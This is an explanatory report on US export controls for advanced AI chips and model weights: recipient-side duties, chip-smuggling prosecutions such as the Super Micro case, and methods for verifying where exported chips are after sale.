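# End-use and recipient-side controls on access to advanced AI compute and model weights

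## How export controls on AI chips and models work, and whom they bind

Export controls are laws that require a seller to get a government's permission before sending certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. Governments have long applied them to weapons and "dual-use" items, which serve both civilian and military purposes. In October 2022 the United States extended them to the specialised chips that companies use to train and run advanced AI. A control on trained models followed in January 2025, but the government said it would not enforce that control and withdrew it in November 2026, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). These rules are part of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces.

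Most of the rules apply at the time of sale. The exporter checks its buyer, applies for a licence if it needs one, and ships the chips. The buyer may then use them for years, and can resell them or rent them out. A supplier-only control leaves the recipient with no duty after the sale, while a recipient-side control gives the buyer, its customers or its government a duty that continues after delivery. US law on AI chips contains some of both, at least on paper, and the dispute is over how much recipients should have to do.

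### Why governments control chips and models

The stated reason for the controls is military. BIS (2023) argued that advanced chips help states develop weapons of mass destruction, other advanced weapons and high-tech surveillance, partly because AI models trained on those chips can improve the design and use of all three. BIS's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) gives a longer list of military uses for China: faster military planning and logistics, autonomous systems for electronic warfare and radar, and calculations for nuclear and hypersonic weapons. BIS quotes this list from its own 2022 rule, so it is the agency's judgement and not independent evidence of what particular Chinese systems do.

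Starting with hardware is also practical. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, sets out three properties of computing power that data, algorithms and trained models lack. Regulators can detect it, because large training runs need buildings and a great deal of electricity. They can exclude people from it by requiring a licence before a buyer can obtain chips. And they can quantify it in arithmetic operations, which give a rough measure of what a developer could build.

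Chips are only an input to training. Training produces the model weights, a set of learned numbers, and anyone with a copy can run the model without paying to train it. A government worried about what a model can do therefore has some reason to control the weights as well as the chips.

### The terms of US export law

BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* (2025) defines an export as a shipment or transmission out of the United States by any means, such as flying a crate of servers from California to Frankfurt. Releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States also counts, and is called a "deemed export". BIS's *§ 734.14 Reexport* defines a reexport as a shipment from one foreign country to another, such as the Frankfurt buyer sending the servers on to Hanoi.

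BIS's *Guidance on reexports, exports from abroad, and transfers (in-country)* (2015) described an in-country transfer as a shipment, transmission or release from one person to another inside a single foreign country. *§ 734.16 Transfer (in-country)*, which BIS adopted in 2016, defines it instead as a change in end use or end user, so the item doesn't have to move. If the Frankfurt firm keeps the servers in the same rack but switches them from weather forecasts to missile design, that counts as a transfer. This wording lets US rules reach chips already installed abroad.

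The end user is the person abroad who receives the item and ultimately uses it. BIS excludes forwarding agents and other intermediaries, so a hospital that runs the servers is an end user, but a warehouse that stored them in transit is not. The end use is what that user does with the item, such as reading X-rays. An end-user control requires a licence because of who will use the item, and an end-use control requires one because of what it will be used for.

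Country Group D:5 is the EAR's list of countries under a US arms embargo. It includes China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, and Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) also names, among others, Belarus, Cambodia and Nicaragua. The chip rules generally treat Macau the same way, though it is not on the list. Total processing performance (TPP) is the EAR's measure of a chip's computing power, and aggregate TPP is the sum over a group of chips. According to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), the November 2026 rule on rented computing power applies above an aggregate TPP of 12 million, equivalent to a thousand chips rated at 12,000 TPP each.

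Much depends on what the seller knew. BIS defines knowledge to include both certainty and awareness of a high probability, and officials may infer that awareness when a person consciously disregards facts or wilfully avoids them. Suppose a seller learns that a customer has no premises and that its director also runs a Shenzhen company that cannot buy the chips. If he completes the sale without asking about either fact, he will struggle to plead ignorance.

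Such warning signs are called red flags. The stock example from BIS is a small bakery that orders several sophisticated lasers. The procedure runs as follows:

- If nothing looks odd, the exporter may take the customer's word, and in general it has no duty to verify it.
- If there is a red flag, the exporter must inquire about the end use, the end user or the destination.
- If the answer explains the oddity, the sale may go ahead. If it does not, the exporter should drop the sale or put the facts to BIS. An exporter that proceeds anyway risks a finding that it had knowledge.

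A firm may not "self-blind", for instance by telling its sales staff to steer customers away from discussing end use. An employee's knowledge can count as the firm's.

For AI chips, the 2025 guidance adds more specific red flags: a customer that bought no such chips before October 2022, a delivery to a residential address of more chips than an individual could use, and a data centre that cannot confirm it has the electricity and cooling to run the servers. It also recommends that suppliers check new customers even when no red flag has appeared, by looking up the date of incorporation, tracing ownership and obtaining a signed end-user certification. These checks are advice on good practice, and the older rule still applies that an exporter may believe its customer if it sees no red flags.

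### The chip rules of 2022 and 2023

The October 2022 rule, aimed at China, put controls on certain advanced chips, computers that contain them, supercomputers and chipmaking machines. A year later BIS simplified the technical test for chips and extended the controls to destinations in Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, except those also in one of two groups of closer partners. Licence applications for Macau and D:5 countries, including China, faced a presumption of denial. Applications for the other destinations had a presumption of approval, unless the buyer or its ultimate parent was headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country. According to Legal 500's summary of the rules before the changes of November 2026, licences were required for about 40 countries and for companies anywhere in the world with such a headquarters or parent. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Munich therefore needs a licence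 for chips that a German company there may be able to buy without one.

On 31 May 2026 BIS confirmed that the worldwide headquarters rule covers any company whose ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, wherever the subsidiary is. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reported that US officials disagreed over whether the rule had ever had a gap, and suggested that Chinese firms might have bought chips without licences for 18 months. The lawyers in Liu's *What does Washington's latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?* (2026) read the guidance as a clarification of an existing bar. If they are right, the rule's text had no gap, and the problem was how sellers understood it or how BIS enforced it.

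### Who answers for a chip after resale

AI chips often change hands several times before anyone uses them. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes three sales routes. Some customers buy directly from a chip designer such as Nvidia, and others buy from server makers such as Dell, Lenovo or Super Micro. The remaining sales go through a few large distributors, which rarely sell to end customers and instead supply smaller resellers scattered around the world.

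Nvidia and the server builders are not responsible for what happens to chips after a distributor or reseller sells them on, unless they had knowledge that the reseller meant to divert them. Diversion means passing chips to a user, place or use that the authorisation did not allow. The knowledge test protects an honest manufacturer from liability for strangers' crimes, but a manufacturer two or three sales away from the end user will seldom hear anything that could count as knowledge.

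US law also binds the foreign reseller, which is directly involved in the deal. Avellar and Grunewald quote the official maxim that "the law follows the goods". According to BIS's reexport guidance, an item of US origin stays under the EAR however many times its owners resell it. In form this is already a recipient-side control, since a buyer in Frankfurt must get its own licence before it sends a controlled server to a forbidden destination.

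BIS can enforce that duty on its own by imposing civil penalties on a foreign company and barring it from receiving US exports. Criminal cases need the Justice Department, an indictment and usually an extradition. BIS can also place a foreign party on the Entity List, which means suppliers need a licence to sell to it. The 2025 guidance warns that BIS may do this even where the party has broken no rule, if its conduct runs against US security interests. The threat of listing gives a cloud company that hopes to buy the next generation of chips more reason to comply than a shell company set up to handle one shipment, which has very little to lose.

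Enforcers must establish what happened before they can impose a penalty. Avellar and Grunewald point out that tracing chips through a foreign company requires access to its records and perhaps a visit to its premises, which may be impractical without formal cooperation between the two governments. They conclude that checks on export paperwork can realistically show only whether US companies and their overseas subsidiaries are selling directly to prohibited customers. Ansari similarly objects that the chip controls as a whole depend on someone being able to verify use after the sale and detect diversion through third countries, but do not supply the means to do either.

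### Four parties and their possible duties

A control can bind the supplier, the company that receives the chips or weights, that company's customers, or the government of the country where the recipient operates. Which of these parties can sensibly carry a duty depends on the duty.

| Duty | What it requires | Who can carry it |
|---|---|---|
| Use limits | Keep chips or models away from stated purposes, such as weapons design | Recipient company, its customers |
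| Consent before onward transfer | Ask the supplying government before reselling, moving or sharing the item | Recipient company, recipient government |
| Customer checks | Establish who a customer is, who owns it and what it will do | Supplier, recipient company |
| Security standards | Protect buildings, networks and weights against theft | Recipient company |
| Reporting | Send regular accounts of stock, location or customers | Supplier, recipient company |
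| Inspection | Let officials or auditors see the chips and the records | Recipient company, with its government's consent |
| National law | Make diversion an offence at home, investigate it and prosecute it | Recipient government |

The supplier is the easiest party to bind because it usually has staff and assets in the United States, but it knows little about what happens to the chips after the sale. The recipient company knows where they are and who uses them. BIS has tried to reach the recipient partly through the supplier. The 2025 guidance suggests that suppliers ask each customer to attest that it will comply with the EAR and will "flow-down" the same requirements to its own customers. A cloud provider should also attest that it is not giving companies headquartered in D:5 countries or Macau access to the chips for training AI models. An attestation leaves a record, and a refusal to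 sign may itself be a red flag, but the supplier collecting the attestation has an interest in making the sale.

Duties on the recipient's customers depend on this chain of promises, or on the recipient's willingness to check customers and turn some away. The chain gets weaker as it gets longer, and complex rules weaken it further. Commenters on the 2022 rule told BIS that only a small group of specialists could follow it, and that smaller firms would either break it unknowingly or refuse lawful business to be safe. BIS disagreed that only specialists could follow the rule, but simplified parts of the text. A small reseller that receives flow-down terms from a distributor is in much the same position as those smaller firms.

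BIS cannot write these controls into another country's law. A recipient government has to accept obligations by agreement or pass its own law, and it may decline because foreign inspections and foreign vetoes over domestic companies touch on sovereignty. Its cooperation is still valuable to the supplier because its police can search a warehouse and its courts can order a company to open its books. Avellar and Grunewald find that these powers are missing when US officials act alone.

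### Three routes of onward transfer

Onward transfer is when the first recipient passes on what it received, lawfully or not. It can take three routes, each harder than the last for an outsider to observe without the recipient's cooperation.

One way to evade the controls is to move the chips. A reseller can fly servers elsewhere or sell them to a company in the same city. Smugglers can forge the documents, and nobody has the staff to check the paperwork for every chip. But the hardware has serial numbers, has to travel by some carrier, and needs power and cooling where it is installed. Removing it also leaves an empty rack, which an inspector who knows what should be there can notice.

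In remote access, a customer rents computing power, sends its work to the data centre over the internet and gets the results back. The chips stay at the address on the licence, so an inspector who counts them finds the right number. The evidence of remote use is in the provider's billing records and its logs of which customer used which machines. Ansari rates such records as usable for monitoring today, with the limitation that each provider sees only its own customers. A customer can split its work among several providers, or rent through a company that hides its owner.

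The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had long advised that providing computing power as a service fell outside the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) because the provider ships nothing to the user, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). In July 2026, Avellar and Grunewald still described cloud access as not directly regulated, although a licence could already be required where a party knew that model training would support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. The rule of November 2026 changed that position.

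An honest cloud provider can monitor a customer's use hour by hour and cut the customer off, which no manufacturer can do with a server that has gone missing. Renting is harder to observe mainly for people outside the provider, and for everyone if the provider is complicit.

Of the ways to gain access to advanced AI, copying model weights leaves the least evidence. The original file stays in place, so an inventory would show nothing missing. The copy requires no shipping or ongoing support from a supplier, and if the new holder runs it on private hardware, no outside provider has billing records or usage logs to examine. The supplier may never learn that the copy exists, and cannot recall it if it does. Running a large model still takes a fair number of capable chips, so hardware controls partly limit what the new holder can do with it.

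## Smuggled servers: the Super Micro indictment and Megaspeed

In March 2026 US prosecutors charged three men with conspiring to divert AI servers to China through a company in Southeast Asia. All three had worked for or with Super Micro Computer, a California firm that builds servers around Nvidia's chips. Business Standard's *US charges Super Micro co-founder with smuggling AI chips to China* described the case as the biggest chip-smuggling prosecution since the United States restricted Nvidia's shipments to China in 2022. One of the men has pleaded guilty, and another denies the charges and awaits trial. If prosecutors are right, the company that bought the servers took part in the scheme, which makes the case a hard test for controls that rely on the recipient.

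### The alleged route to China

Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw co-founded Super Micro and was a board member and senior vice president. Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang was a manager in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was an outside broker whom prosecutors call a "fixer". According to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, a press release, Liaw and Chang worked with other brokers whose customers were in China. They allegedly directed executives of a Southeast Asian company, which prosecutors identify only as Company-1, to order servers as though for its own use. Prosecutors describe the route as follows:

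1. Company-1 ordered the servers from Super Micro. Its executives and the defendants supplied false records that showed it as the end user.
2. Super Micro, which assembled many of the servers in the United States, shipped them to its facilities in Taiwan and then to Company-1 elsewhere in Southeast Asia.
3. A logistics company repacked the servers in unmarked boxes.
4. The boxes went on to buyers in China.

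The servers contained advanced Nvidia chips, including the H200 and B200, which need a US licence for export to China. Neither the defendants nor Super Micro had one.

Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers between 2024 and 2025. News reports often wrongly give this purchase total as the amount smuggled. Prosecutors allege that "massive quantities" of servers reached China, but they give a value for only part of that flow, at least $510 million between late April and mid-May 2025.

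The rush was probably a response to a rule the outgoing Biden administration announced in January 2025, which would have required licences for AI chips sent to Southeast Asia from the middle of May. Liaw allegedly wrote to a Company-1 executive that month, "We need to speed these up before May 13!" The Trump administration scrapped the rule, and Business Standard reported in March 2026 that Nvidia's chips still needed no US licence for countries such as Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. No official had to approve a sale to an ordinary buyer in one of those countries, so the companies involved had to judge the buyer themselves.

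Super Micro had a strong commercial reason to be lenient when vetting Company-1's orders. The Wire China's *Inside Job* (2026) put Company-1's share of Super Micro's revenue from 2024 to 2025 at 5%.

### How the checks allegedly failed

As Company-1's purchases grew, Super Micro's compliance team put holds on shipments and began audits, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), which summarises the indictment. Liaw and Chang allegedly took steps to get the holds lifted. Chang is also accused of working with Company-1's executives to control the auditors' access, arranging for a "friendly" auditor, and helping to produce false leases that made it look as if Company-1 had enough data-centre space for everything it was buying. Too little space would have been a red flag, but forged leases can deceive a supplier that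 checks only documents.

Prosecutors say the defendants placed thousands of "dummy" servers, non-working replicas of Super Micro's products, where Company-1 claimed to store its stock, and showed them to people who came to see the real ones. Super Micro's own auditors visited one such warehouse in August 2025, after the real servers had left for China.

Some of the same replicas were allegedly used again in December 2025, when the Commerce Department visited for a post-shipment verification, which checks that exported goods are where the exporter said they would be. To prepare, Sun and another broker used a hair dryer to loosen serial-number stickers, moved the stickers onto the replicas and their boxes, and then repacked the replicas in Super Micro's packaging. Surveillance cameras in the warehouse filmed them. During the visit, Sun made false statements to a Commerce Department officer,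 according to the indictment as reported in The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*.

An earlier inquiry, led by a Super Micro board member in 2024, examined 11 export transactions and found no evidence that anyone at the company had tried to evade export controls or knew of any diversion. Gerut (2026), in *Supermicro investigation clears CEO in alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme*, noted that the alleged scheme was under way at the time, according to the dates in court records. Eleven transactions are a small sample, and the scheme allegedly relied on putting false documents into the seller's own files, so a review of those files would have had trouble detecting it.

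### Where the case stands

Sun pleaded guilty in Manhattan on 8 October 2026 to four conspiracy counts: violating export controls, smuggling goods, defrauding the United States and obstructing justice. The court will sentence him in September 2027 (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). Liaw has pleaded not guilty. The court moved his trial from November 2026 to March 2027 after his lawyer disclosed that a grand jury had subpoenaed Super Micro for documents, which he argued could help the defence. Chang has not appeared in court, and the charges against him and Liaw remain unproven.

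Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro. Its chief executive has called the company a victim of the men's conduct. In August 2026 the company reported that an inquiry led by its independent directors had found no evidence that current senior managers knew of the scheme. It published few details of what the inquiry had examined. The company also said it had dismissed some employees in sales, technical support and business development for breaking company rules. The Securities and Exchange Commission, the US regulator of listed companies, has demanded documents about Super Micro's customers, including Company-1. Nvidia responded to the charges in March by saying that strict compliance was a top priority and that it worked closely with customers and the government.

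### Megaspeed

Megaspeed is a Singapore company whose Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, imported AI processors and servers for data centres in Malaysia. As in the Super Micro case, the suspicion is that servers declared for one country went on to another, but the public evidence against Megaspeed is much weaker.

In February 2025, Singapore's police and customs service began investigating several companies, including Megaspeed, over possible false declarations in the purchase of servers. According to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026), the companies had bought servers and sent them through Singapore to Malaysia. Police wanted to know whether the servers had then left Malaysia, contrary to the companies' declarations. Singapore learned of US interest in Megaspeed only in June 2025, when BIS conducted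 its own check there with the company's agreement.

The police could not tell from declarations filed in Singapore where the servers had ended up, so they asked for records from the seller and from the countries the servers had passed through. Super Micro was one of the suppliers they asked about. The ministry says that the company gave limited cooperation and that repeated requests to the US Justice Department and the FBI since September 2025 have brought limited help. Mint's *What to know about Super Micro Computer as Singapore probes alleged diversion* reported that Super Micro disputes the ministry's account of its cooperation and says it has been responsive to Singapore.

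In February 2026 the police concluded that they lacked the evidence to show that Megaspeed's former chief executive had committed an offence over the declarations. Their investigation of the company and six other people was still open in November. None of the six has been in Singapore since the investigation began.

Malaysia's trade ministry is examining whether Speedmatrix re-exported any of the hardware, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*. The ministry has not yet established that any was re-exported, and the prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, has said there is no evidence that the hardware left the country. Megaspeed says it puts compliance with US rules first and has cooperated with BIS's inspections. On 12 November 2026 it announced that it had hired a US law firm to count its chips and assess its compliance independently. It has not disclosed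 how many chips it owns, which models they are, or whether BIS found any violations.

The count could answer part of the question, but only if someone compares it with the suppliers' sales records. For example, someone who counted 5,000 chips in a warehouse wouldn't know that any were missing unless they knew the company had bought 8,000. Singapore's police have been seeking this kind of supplier record for more than a year.

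### Other prosecutions

Smaller cases show other weak points. Alan Hao Hsu of Missouri City, Texas, pleaded guilty in a scheme involving $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips. KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025) reported that he bought them from a supplier in North Carolina through Hao Global, which the US attorney called a shell company with virtually no assets. More than $50 million came from companies and people with ties to China. The shipping papers described the chips as adapter modules and similar goods. Because Hao Global was an American buyer, the supplier's sale was domestic, and the export happened only when the recipient shipped the chips abroad. Checking the buyer's finances would have been more useful than checking where the chips were going.

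Another case shows how buyers prepare for such scrutiny. The Department of Justice charged a Chinese national and two US citizens with conspiring to smuggle AI chips. It quoted a June 2023 group chat in which one of them passed on a request for more details of the buyer's company, customers and revenue, and another replied that he had faked those details weeks earlier. At least two of their deals still fell through. In October 2026, prosecutors also charged a California man with sending $300 million worth of AI servers to China.

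聯合新聞網's *涉轉賣高階伺服器案…法院昨開庭 被告否認犯罪、檢控隱匿*, a Taiwanese court report, describes a case in which a company called Feihu bought 130 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips from Super Micro. Nvidia and Super Micro sent staff to inspect the data centre where Feihu said it would install them. Prosecutors allege that Feihu passed off a price quotation from the data centre as a lease, and that the space could not have supported 130 such servers. A manager at Nvidia's Taiwan branch allegedly knew this, hid it from Nvidia's inspectors and pressed for the sale to go through quickly.

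Customs officers were harder to get past. When the last 56 servers were about to be sent to Japan for onward shipment, customs demanded a Taiwanese export permit for strategic goods. One of the accused applied using invented information and made a mistake. In August, prosecutors charged eight people with breach of trust and forgery. One of them, the data centre's project manager, denies any crime.

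### The scale of the smuggling

The prosecutions only partly show how many chips have reached China, because prosecutors mostly give amounts in dollars. Neither Justice Department release on the Super Micro case gives a number of chips. In one, an FBI official refers to "hundreds of servers", while the corresponding passage in the other, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, uses "significant quantities". Both releases allege thousands of dummy servers. If each dummy stood in for one real server, and each real server held eight chips, a common design, then every thousand dummies would correspond to 8,000 missing chips, and the scheme would have moved well over 10,000 in total. The FBI official's "hundreds" would suggest fewer.

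The dollar figures from different cases can't be added up to a reliable total. The $2.5 billion in the Super Micro case is the value of what Company-1 bought. The $160 million in the Texas case is the value of the chips in the scheme, and the US attorney said that agents had seized millions of dollars' worth and kept about $100 million more from going overseas. Some of the charges are unproven. A total would also leave out any schemes prosecutors haven't found, and the Super Micro scheme allegedly ran for about two years inside a listed company with a compliance department. The cases make it hard to dismiss smuggling as small-scale, but they don't show what share of China's computing power it supplies.

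### What a duty on the recipient would have changed

The EAR already imposed a recipient-side duty on Company-1, which was to obtain a licence for reexports, and the company allegedly ignored it. Also requiring a promise not to resell would have made no difference, since a company willing to forge end-user records would presumably sign that too. Other duties might have been more effective if someone outside the scheme could check compliance.

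| Where the check failed | Duty that might have helped | If the recipient is in on the scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of the buyer: false end-user records, a shell company | Register with the local government and prove ownership and source of funds | Harder to fake than a letter to a salesman, and a lie becomes a local offence |
| Site capacity: false leases | Let the landlord and the power company confirm the contracts | Works only if they are honest |
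| Inspection: dummy servers | Show the machines running and match them to the seller's records | Exposes replicas, but usually after the real servers have gone |
| Onward shipment: unmarked boxes, false descriptions | Obtain an export permit from the local government | Works if customs officers recognise the goods and ask for the permit |
| Investigation: records spread over several countries | Keep records of every transfer and hand them over on request | A guilty company may destroy or forge them, so police also need the supplier's copy |

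Duties work best against a dishonest buyer when the evidence goes to someone who gains nothing from the sale. In the Super Micro case, it went to the compliance team, and two of the people accused of interfering with that team were colleagues with an interest in the orders. If the buyer had been required to report its stock directly to BIS or its own government, those colleagues would have had no compliance hold to lift. The buyer could still have reported falsely, and the Commerce Department's visit in December 2025 shows how far the defendants were allegedly prepared to go to support a false report.

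Inspections can come too late to stop smuggling. The $510 million worth of servers left for China in the spring of 2025, Super Micro conducted its audit in August, and the Commerce Department visited in December. Even an inspector who had switched on every machine would have discovered the loss months after it happened. A supplier could limit the damage by holding back each delivery until the buyer had shown that the previous one was installed and running. Company-1 would then have had trouble getting beyond its first large order. The delays would also hurt honest buyers trying to fill new data centres.

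Police in the recipient's country may also need help from abroad, as Singapore's did with Super Micro's records. If the United States wants recipient governments to investigate diversion, it may have to commit to getting American suppliers to answer their requests.

Criminal cases also give a skewed picture of recipients, because prosecutors bring conspiracy charges where they believe people meant to break the law. The recipients in these cases are therefore mostly accused of taking part. Duties to check customers and report transfers may have more effect on companies that simply don't ask questions. The project manager in the Taiwanese case compares his company to a landlord and says that customers in the industry often move their servers. A data centre with a legal duty to report the removal of controlled servers could not treat it as routine.

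## Checking chips after export: inspections, location checks and audits

As the charges in the Super Micro case suggest, a duty on the recipient achieves little unless someone independent can check compliance. Avellar and Grunewald examined ten methods of checking that they think could be running within about a year. They group the methods by whether they establish where the chips are, who has bought or rented them, or what those people use them for.

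| Check | Who performs it | Access the recipient grants | Authors' rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Where the chips are** | | | |
| Export documents | Exporter, auditor or BIS | Not invasive | Low |
| On-site inspection | BIS or auditor | Invasive | High |
| Fixed video cameras | BIS or auditor | Relatively invasive, for setup only | Medium |
| Video walkthrough | BIS or auditor, with the site's staff | Relatively invasive | Medium |
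| Random return requests | BIS or auditor picks, recipient ships | Relatively invasive | High |
| Signal delay | Chipmaker builds it, exporter or recipient runs it | Not invasive | High |
| **Who uses them** | | | |
| Enhanced know-your-customer (KYC) checks | Exporter or auditor | Not invasive | Medium |
| Audits of those KYC checks | Auditor, then BIS | Not invasive | Medium |
| **What for** | | | |
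| Comparing declared use with line of business | Auditor | Not invasive | Low |
| Audits of rented computing power | Cloud provider reports to BIS or auditor | Relatively invasive | Medium |

A high rating means that state-linked buyers, shell companies and smuggling brokers would all find the check difficult to evade. A medium rating means that a sophisticated actor could evade it, and a low rating means that an actor with moderate resources could evade it alone. The ratings are the authors' judgements rather than test results. The high rating for on-site inspection seems too high given the alleged dummy servers in the Super Micro case.

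### Counting chips on site

Before an on-site inspection, the company sends BIS or an auditor its export licence, its end-use statement, a list of serial numbers, a map of the racks and the logs of when the chips arrived. It also names the staff who will accompany the inspectors. On site, inspectors compare the serial numbers of a random sample of chips with the records, photograph the equipment and write up any discrepancies. Inspections take a lot of labour, so Avellar and Grunewald would reserve them for high-risk exports and for cases where another check has found something unusual.

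BIS often lacks an up-to-date list for this comparison. Licence applications and export filings show how many chips a customer has received over time, not how many it holds now, and BIS's general record-keeping rules do not require inventory logs. Data centres that BIS has approved in advance as validated end users must keep such logs and report twice a year. Avellar and Grunewald suggest BIS could extend this duty to others.

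With an accurate list of the chips that should be present, an inspector can detect missing chips by checking a small random sample. If 5% of a large stock is missing, the chance that 60 serial numbers drawn at random all belong to chips that are still there is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 5%. The inspector therefore has about a 95% chance of finding at least one chip missing. A sample of 60 works about as well for 100,000 chips as for 10,000, but detecting a 1% loss with the same confidence requires about 300 draws. The sample must be drawn from the list, because a sample picked from the racks can't include missing chips.

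The calculation assumes that the inspector notices every missing chip in the sample. If each missing chip has been replaced with a replica that bears the right serial number and passes inspection, the chance of discovery is zero however many chips the inspector looks at. If inspectors recognise one replica in ten, each draw has only a 0.5% chance of exposing the loss, and 60 draws find it about 26% of the time. Raising that to 95% would take about 600 draws.

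Making each examination more thorough is therefore better than examining more chips. Avellar and Grunewald advise inspectors to look for tampered labels and test whether the equipment works. They also recommend checking the identity of the people showing inspectors round, because one of the Super Micro defendants allegedly posed as an assistant from the site's law firm. A stronger test is attestation, in which a secret cryptographic key built into the chip proves its identity. The inspector switches the chip on and sends it a fresh challenge. Only the chip with that key can produce the right reply, so an empty case with a sticker on it would fail. Attestation takes longer than reading a label, so inspectors could read many serial numbers and attest only some of the chips.

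Power readings are a cruder cross-check. Ansari notes that data centres already meter their power and that the readings can reveal large computing clusters. If a data centre passed off dummy servers as real ones in use, its power consumption would be conspicuously low. The readings would not expose dummies in a warehouse, because real servers in storage draw no power either.

### Cameras and return requests

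Inspecting by video is cheaper than visiting in person. Avellar and Grunewald describe one version with fixed cameras and another in which an employee carries a camera around the building while an auditor gives directions. The auditor might ask the employee to open a particular server or hold up a code supplied on the spot. Unpredictable requests make it harder to pass off a recording as live, but a synthetic feed generated in real time could still replace the real one. For fixed installations, Avellar and Grunewald propose cameras that cryptographically sign their footage, each in view of at least one other so that any tampering with it would be recorded. Purpose-built cameras of this kind exist for nuclear inspections but are not on general sale.

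A return request lets BIS or an auditor check chips without looking inside the building. They pick serial numbers at random from a central registry, and the owner has perhaps 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby US embassy, consulate or commercial office. Staff there examine the chips and send them back. The short deadline makes it hard to retrieve a chip from another country in time. Failing to deliver would lead to an investigation or a site visit.

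Avellar and Grunewald argue that data centres could cope with return requests because they already replace faulty chips. In a fleet of 1,056 Nvidia A100 and H100 chips at a US supercomputing centre, technicians replaced about 0.45% a year. The authors expect return requests to add only a small fraction to this work, but that depends on the size of the site. At that rate, a data centre with 10,000 chips would replace about 45 a year, so one sample of 60 would more than double the number of removals. At a site with 100,000 chips, the same sample would add only about 13%. The authors suggest that BIS could lend replacement chips to reduce the disruption.

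The registry is the harder part because it would have to record resales between foreign companies, and some of those companies and their governments may not cooperate. Embassy staff would also need secure storage and enough training to recognise a replica or a chip with another chip's serial number. The paper suggests starting in a few high-risk places, such as Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand.

### Measuring distance by signal delay

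Chips can also help to show where they are without leaving their racks. *Tracking AI Chips*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes location verification as a key proposal for strengthening enforcement. Avellar and Grunewald favour a method that uses trusted "landmark" servers at known addresses. A landmark sends a challenge to a chip, the chip signs a reply with its built-in key, and the landmark records how long the exchange took.

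Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a signal takes 10 milliseconds to travel from the landmark to the chip and back, the chip is within about 1,000 kilometres, the distance light covers in 5 milliseconds. The true distance is usually much smaller, because cables do not run straight and network equipment adds delay.

The usefulness of that result depends on how far the landmark is from China. Shenzhen is roughly 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a chip there would need at least about 26 milliseconds to reply over fibre to a landmark in Singapore. A chip just across the strait in Malaysia could reply in a few milliseconds, so it would be easy to tell apart from one in Shenzhen. Around Hanoi, the same 10-millisecond reply would not rule out Shenzhen, which is less than 900 kilometres away. Near such borders, landmarks would have to be close to the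 data centres and the time limit for replies would have to be shorter.

A cheater can easily add delay by sending the signal on a detour. This hides the chip's position by making it look farther away, but does not prove that it is nearby, so a verifier can treat a slow reply as a failed check. Removing delay is harder, but Avellar and Grunewald warn that private fibre and fast links could make a distant chip look closer than it is. That would deceive a verifier who judged distances by the speed of ordinary internet traffic. A verifier who used the speed of light in fibre would be much safer, although radio signals travel through air about 50% faster and would increase the limit in the example to 1,500 kilometres. An attacker could also take control of a landmark server and falsify its measurements.

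The estimated cost is less than $1 million for the chip software and between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year for the landmarks. Developers have built a rudimentary version for Nvidia's H100.

Signal delay can't locate a chip that is switched off, and smuggled servers may spend weeks in boxes. In the Super Micro case, the servers allegedly went from Company-1 to China without ever running at the address on the paperwork. A location check would have received no response from them. A missing response becomes evidence if the buyer has to bring each chip online by a certain date and someone keeps a list of those that haven't come online.

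### Nvidia's location software

Nvidia already offers software that does some of this checking. In December 2025 it introduced Fleet Intelligence, an optional tool for managing data centres. Customers install a program that sends data on their chips' health, use and location to a service run by Nvidia. Jacobs pointed out in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that operators with something to hide could decline to use it.

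In November 2026, Nvidia began requiring the software from Southeast Asian cloud companies seeking official partner status, which brings preferred access to its chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. On 30 November it announced that all "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States would have to install it. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reported that the system covered more than 100,000 chips and that Nvidia would use it to confirm their identity and location during BIS inspections. Nvidia has not disclosed any penalties for refusing.

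TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) adds that Nvidia has given no timetable and has not explained exactly how it will verify locations during audits. The software runs on Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, but provides cryptographic attestation only for the last two generations. The H100 and H200, which feature in several smuggling cases, are Hopper chips.

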